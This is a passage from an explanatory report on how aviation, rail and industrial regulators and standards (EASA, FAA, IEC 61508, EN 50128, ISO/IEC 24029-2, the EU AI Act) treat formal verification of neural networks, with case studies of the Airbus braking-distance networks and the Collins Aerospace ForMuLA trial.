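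In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07, which builds on this guidance. It sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply that framework to individual areas of aviation.

The industry standard meant to supply the missing detail, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is writing it. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information is due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, which engineers often use to train controllers.

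The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual projects instead of writing general guidance first. An applicant proposes a network for a specific job and agrees with the FAA, in an "issue paper", on what evidence will suffice. The FAA wants to begin with low-criticality functions and with networks that don't change in operation. This approach would let an applicant offer a formal proof without waiting for a standard, but the agreement covers only that project.

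### Industrial and rail systems

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function that works continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. Railways use the same four levels, and EN 50128 was their software standard in Europe for many years.

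| Level | One dangerous failure per | Formal proof in IEC 61508 | Formal proof in EN 50128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | no recommendation | recommended |
| SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours | recommended | recommended |
| SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours | recommended | highly recommended |
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | highly recommended | highly recommended |

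A "highly recommended" technique is close to compulsory, because engineers who leave it out have to justify their choice to an assessor. They can still use an approved combination of other techniques.

Engineers calculate these failure rates mainly for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The standards therefore prescribe development and verification techniques for software at each level, so engineers don't have to run the impossibly long tests described earlier. This approach makes it easy to credit a proof, but it also means nobody has calculated how much a given proof lowers the failure rate.

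The standards were written for conventional code, which an engineer can read and compare with a specification. The code that runs a neural network is a short series of multiplications and additions, and the network's behavior depends almost entirely on its weights. An assessor could therefore accept a proof about that code without learning whether the network does its job.

IEC 61508 (from SIL 2 upwards) and EN 50128 (at all four levels) also advise against using AI to decide how a system should correct its own faults. This doesn't rule out neural networks for other purposes, but an applicant would have little guidance on how to develop one. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023, with a transition period that ended in late 2026. It still recommends techniques by level.

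ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, divides AI technology into three classes. In the first, engineers can apply existing safety standards in full. In the second, they cannot, but they can identify additional methods to cover what the standards miss. In the third, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small valve controller with a proved rule would probably fit one of the first two classes, but a network that detects people on a railway track would be much harder to justify placing there. The report contains no requirements, but its committee has been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would include them.

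### A standard for robustness proofs

ISO/IEC (2023) published 24029-2, a standard devoted to formal methods for neural networks, in August 2023. It covers four kinds of property:

- **Stability:** how far the output stays the same when the input changes.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output varies when the input changes.
- **Relevance:** how strongly each input affects the output compared with the others.
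- **Reachability:** whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states.

The standard requires users to define the network's domain by clear, measurable attributes. For a camera, these might include the minimum size of an object and the range of viewing angles. An engineer could then try to prove, for example, that rotating a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees never changes the label the network gives it.

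ISO/IEC acknowledge that a local guarantee for one picture doesn't extend to others, and that global properties are harder to define for inputs such as pixels. Their document helps an assessor judge whether the company chose and applied a formal method properly, but it doesn't set a sufficient level of robustness for a railway or a power grid.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management or operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A network that prevents a water tank from overflowing would probably qualify. A network that only minimizes the cost of running a power grid might not, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

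The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Separate legislation covers aviation and rail, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates that legislation.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The Act doesn't explicitly require formal proof. Either a proof or test results could support a claim of robustness.

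Providers of safety components for infrastructure generally assess their own compliance, without outside approval before the system goes on the market. A weak proof could therefore go unchallenged until an authority inspects the file or something goes wrong. Once the European Commission has listed harmonised European standards, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that those standards cover.

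### Qualifying the tools

If engineers skip a check because a tool has already done it, a fault in the tool can lead to a fault in the aircraft. DO-178C therefore requires them to qualify any tool that replaces or automates part of the process, unless they verify its output in some other way. A companion document, DO-330, defines five qualification levels, with TQL-1 the strictest.

A verifier can miss an error in a network but can't introduce one. If engineers use it only to automate an analysis, it needs the lowest tool qualification level, TQL-5. If they also use its result to drop other checks, it needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1, because its mistakes could end up in the installed program.

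Even TQL-5 requires engineers to specify what the tool must do and show that it does this where they use it. This is difficult for research verifiers, which change every year and sometimes give wrong answers in competitions. Each new version may need requalification. With proof certificates, engineers can instead use a qualified checker to verify the output of an unqualified verifier.

IEC 61508 and the railway standards sort software tools into three classes. T1 covers tools that cannot affect the program or its verification, such as text editors. T2 covers tools that might miss an error, such as verifiers, and T3 covers tools that might introduce one, such as compilers. By the same logic, the software that trains a network belongs to T3, because it produces the weights.

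EASA's guidance avoids much of this problem. Applicants must qualify the training software only if they want credit for the claim that it reliably produces a safe network. The agency prefers them to rely on checks of the finished network instead, which suits formal verification. ISO/IEC 24029-2 has no clause devoted to tool qualification, and the AI Act sets no qualification levels for verifiers.

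### The Airbus braking-distance network

Airbus has studied a network that estimates how far an aircraft will travel before it stops on the runway. Authorities have already validated detailed models for this, but those models need too much memory and computing time to run on board, so the network acts as a fast substitute, or surrogate. Its specification is unusually clear because its answers can be checked against the validated models.

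Underestimating an aircraft's braking distance may send it off the end of the runway, while overestimating it may lead the crew to abandon a landing needlessly. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) therefore defines safety as never giving a shorter distance than the reference model.

An ordinarily trained network underestimated the distance in 55 per cent of test cases. The Airbus team added a fixed amount to every estimate, large enough to remove all underestimates among 181,000 calibration examples. They also changed the training so that the network would need a smaller correction. They could then guarantee underestimates in at most 4 cases in 10,000, with only a one-in-a-billion chance that the guarantee was wrong because of an unlucky sample of calibration examples. These changes made the estimates less accurate on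 average, raising the mean squared error from 5.3 to 94. The guarantee holds only if landings in service resemble the examples.

To cover every input, the team divided the input range into small cells. Suppose one cell contains speeds from 60 to 62 metres per second, and the reference distance at 62 is 1,500 metres. Since braking distance increases with speed, the reference never exceeds 1,500 in the cell. If bound propagation shows that the network's estimate is at least 1,510 throughout, the network is safe for the whole cell. The team's open-source tool, decomon, computes these bounds and can split a cell without running the reference model again.

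Ducoffe also describes a network designed to overestimate the distance for every input. Its typical error was 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network. Adding 300 to every training distance instead gave an error of 302.6 but did not guarantee an overestimate. A warning system that overestimates by so much could reject many runways that are long enough.

#### Worse brakes, longer distance

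For the second property, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, check whether the estimated distance ever falls when the brakes get worse. Each of the aircraft's four brakes can be normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, in order of increasing severity. One state of the aircraft is worse than another if at least one brake is worse and none is better. The network in this study has 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLUs.

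The inputs distinguish 225 brake states, which gave the researchers 10,800 pairs of sets to compare. For each pair, they wrote two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and searched for a case that broke the rule, then for one that obeyed it. The results show whether the rule holds in all cases, only some or none.

Where the rule held only in part, the researchers split the remaining inputs, such as speed, into smaller cells and tried again. Suppose the rule fails throughout one of four equal cells, holds in part of another and holds throughout the other two. It then fails on between 25 and 50 per cent of the input range. If splitting the mixed cell into four gives one complete failure, one mixed cell and two successes, the estimate narrows to between 31 and 38 per cent. After five rounds, the finest grid for the Airbus network had more than 100 million cells. The work took less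 than ten hours on a laptop.

The result is a map of where the network breaks the rule, with upper and lower limits on the total size of those regions. This is more useful for certification than knowing only that the network breaks the rule somewhere, because engineers could prevent the aircraft from using the network in those regions or switch to a conventional calculation there. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest that future regulations may require formal verification of this property.

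#### Abstract interpretation on a small example

Abstract interpretation, the theory behind interval and linear bounds, replaces exact values with sets that are easier to compute. Airbus already uses it on conventional flight software, for instance to rule out divisions by zero. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* demonstrated it on a neural network in a tutorial at Airbus. The network was a toy example with six inputs (including weight, speed and altitude) and 12 hidden ReLUs, so its results are not evidence about an Airbus product.

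The first task was to prove that the aircraft can always stop on a runway of length 2,500, for every combination of inputs in the allowed ranges. The methods gave these upper limits on the network's estimate:

| Method | Longest possible estimate | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 5,586 | no |
| Intervals with symbolic formulas | 5,586 | no |
| DeepPoly | 3,212 | no |
| Symbolic formulas and DeepPoly combined | 2,165 | yes |

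The combined method exchanges bounds between the two analyses at every layer. If it had only taken the better of their final answers, the limit would have stayed at 3,212.

The second task was to check whether a change in altitude alone could alter the advice to land or go around, this time with a runway length of 1,864. At a coarse setting, Urban could analyse from 46.9 per cent of the input range with plain intervals to 90.6 per cent with the combined method. At a finer setting, the combined method covered 100 per cent in about two seconds.

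A property can fail even when the analysis has full coverage. With the other five inputs at one extreme corner, raising the altitude from its lowest to its highest value increases the estimate from 1,656 to just over 1,864, and the advice changes from landing to going around. An applicant who reported only "100 per cent analysed" would give an authority the wrong impression.

None of this work led to a reported decision about the network by an authority. Besides tool bugs and the implementation gap, Ducoffe names another obstacle to industrial use, which is that authorities might want one process for all networks. Methods that work for a surrogate with about 50,000 parameters may fail for a language network with more than 86 million.

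### The Collins Aerospace trial

In the other trial, EASA itself worked with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, to study how formal methods could support learning assurance. They published their report, *ForMuLA*, in April 2023. Their example was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong answer doesn't immediately affect an aircraft in flight.

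The partners examined the quality of the data, the stability and robustness of the network, and whether it behaved as intended. Intended behaviour could mean, for example, that stronger signs of wear never increase the estimated life. The partners combined formal methods with statistical techniques because a proof about the network can't show whether the data are good.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess these properties for a set of key objectives in its guidance, but that the tools needed to scale better, especially for networks with many inputs. Its summary doesn't report how many properties the tools proved or how much of the operating domain they covered. The competition results for Collins's remaining-life benchmark can't replace these figures, because its problems use fixed input sets that don't cover all the conditions in which bearings operate.

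The trial identified some formal methods as what EASA calls "efficient means of compliance" with its objectives, but the report recommends no specific method or tool. Collins Aerospace (2023) made a stronger claim, that the project had proposed formal methods for "key certification objectives validated by EASA". It is unclear from this wording whether EASA had validated the objectives or the use of formal methods to meet them. Either way, the project was a study and not an approval of the network.

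EASA used the results in MLEAP, a larger research project on approving machine learning. In that project, EASA and its partners considered speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and camera inspection of aircraft. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that more research is needed to find workable ways to comply with several areas of the guidance.

### What authorities have approved so far

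No neural network is publicly known to have been certified for a safety-critical function with a formal proof as evidence. The certified version of ACAS Xu uses tables instead of a neural network.

Of the projects Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, another one from Collins came closest to certification. Its network suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose a function at level D, the second lowest, because the pilot can ignore the advice. The company described the network's design, operating domain and training data, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence can satisfy its requirements.

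Agreeing on the evidence is progress, but it does not certify a network whose mistakes could cause an accident. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals in Europe by the end of 2025, all under the policy that excludes levels A and B.

EASA does not lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system. Applicants who want to avoid those levels by giving the critical responsibility to a conventional guard around the network have to show that the rest of the system would prevent an accident when the network is wrong.
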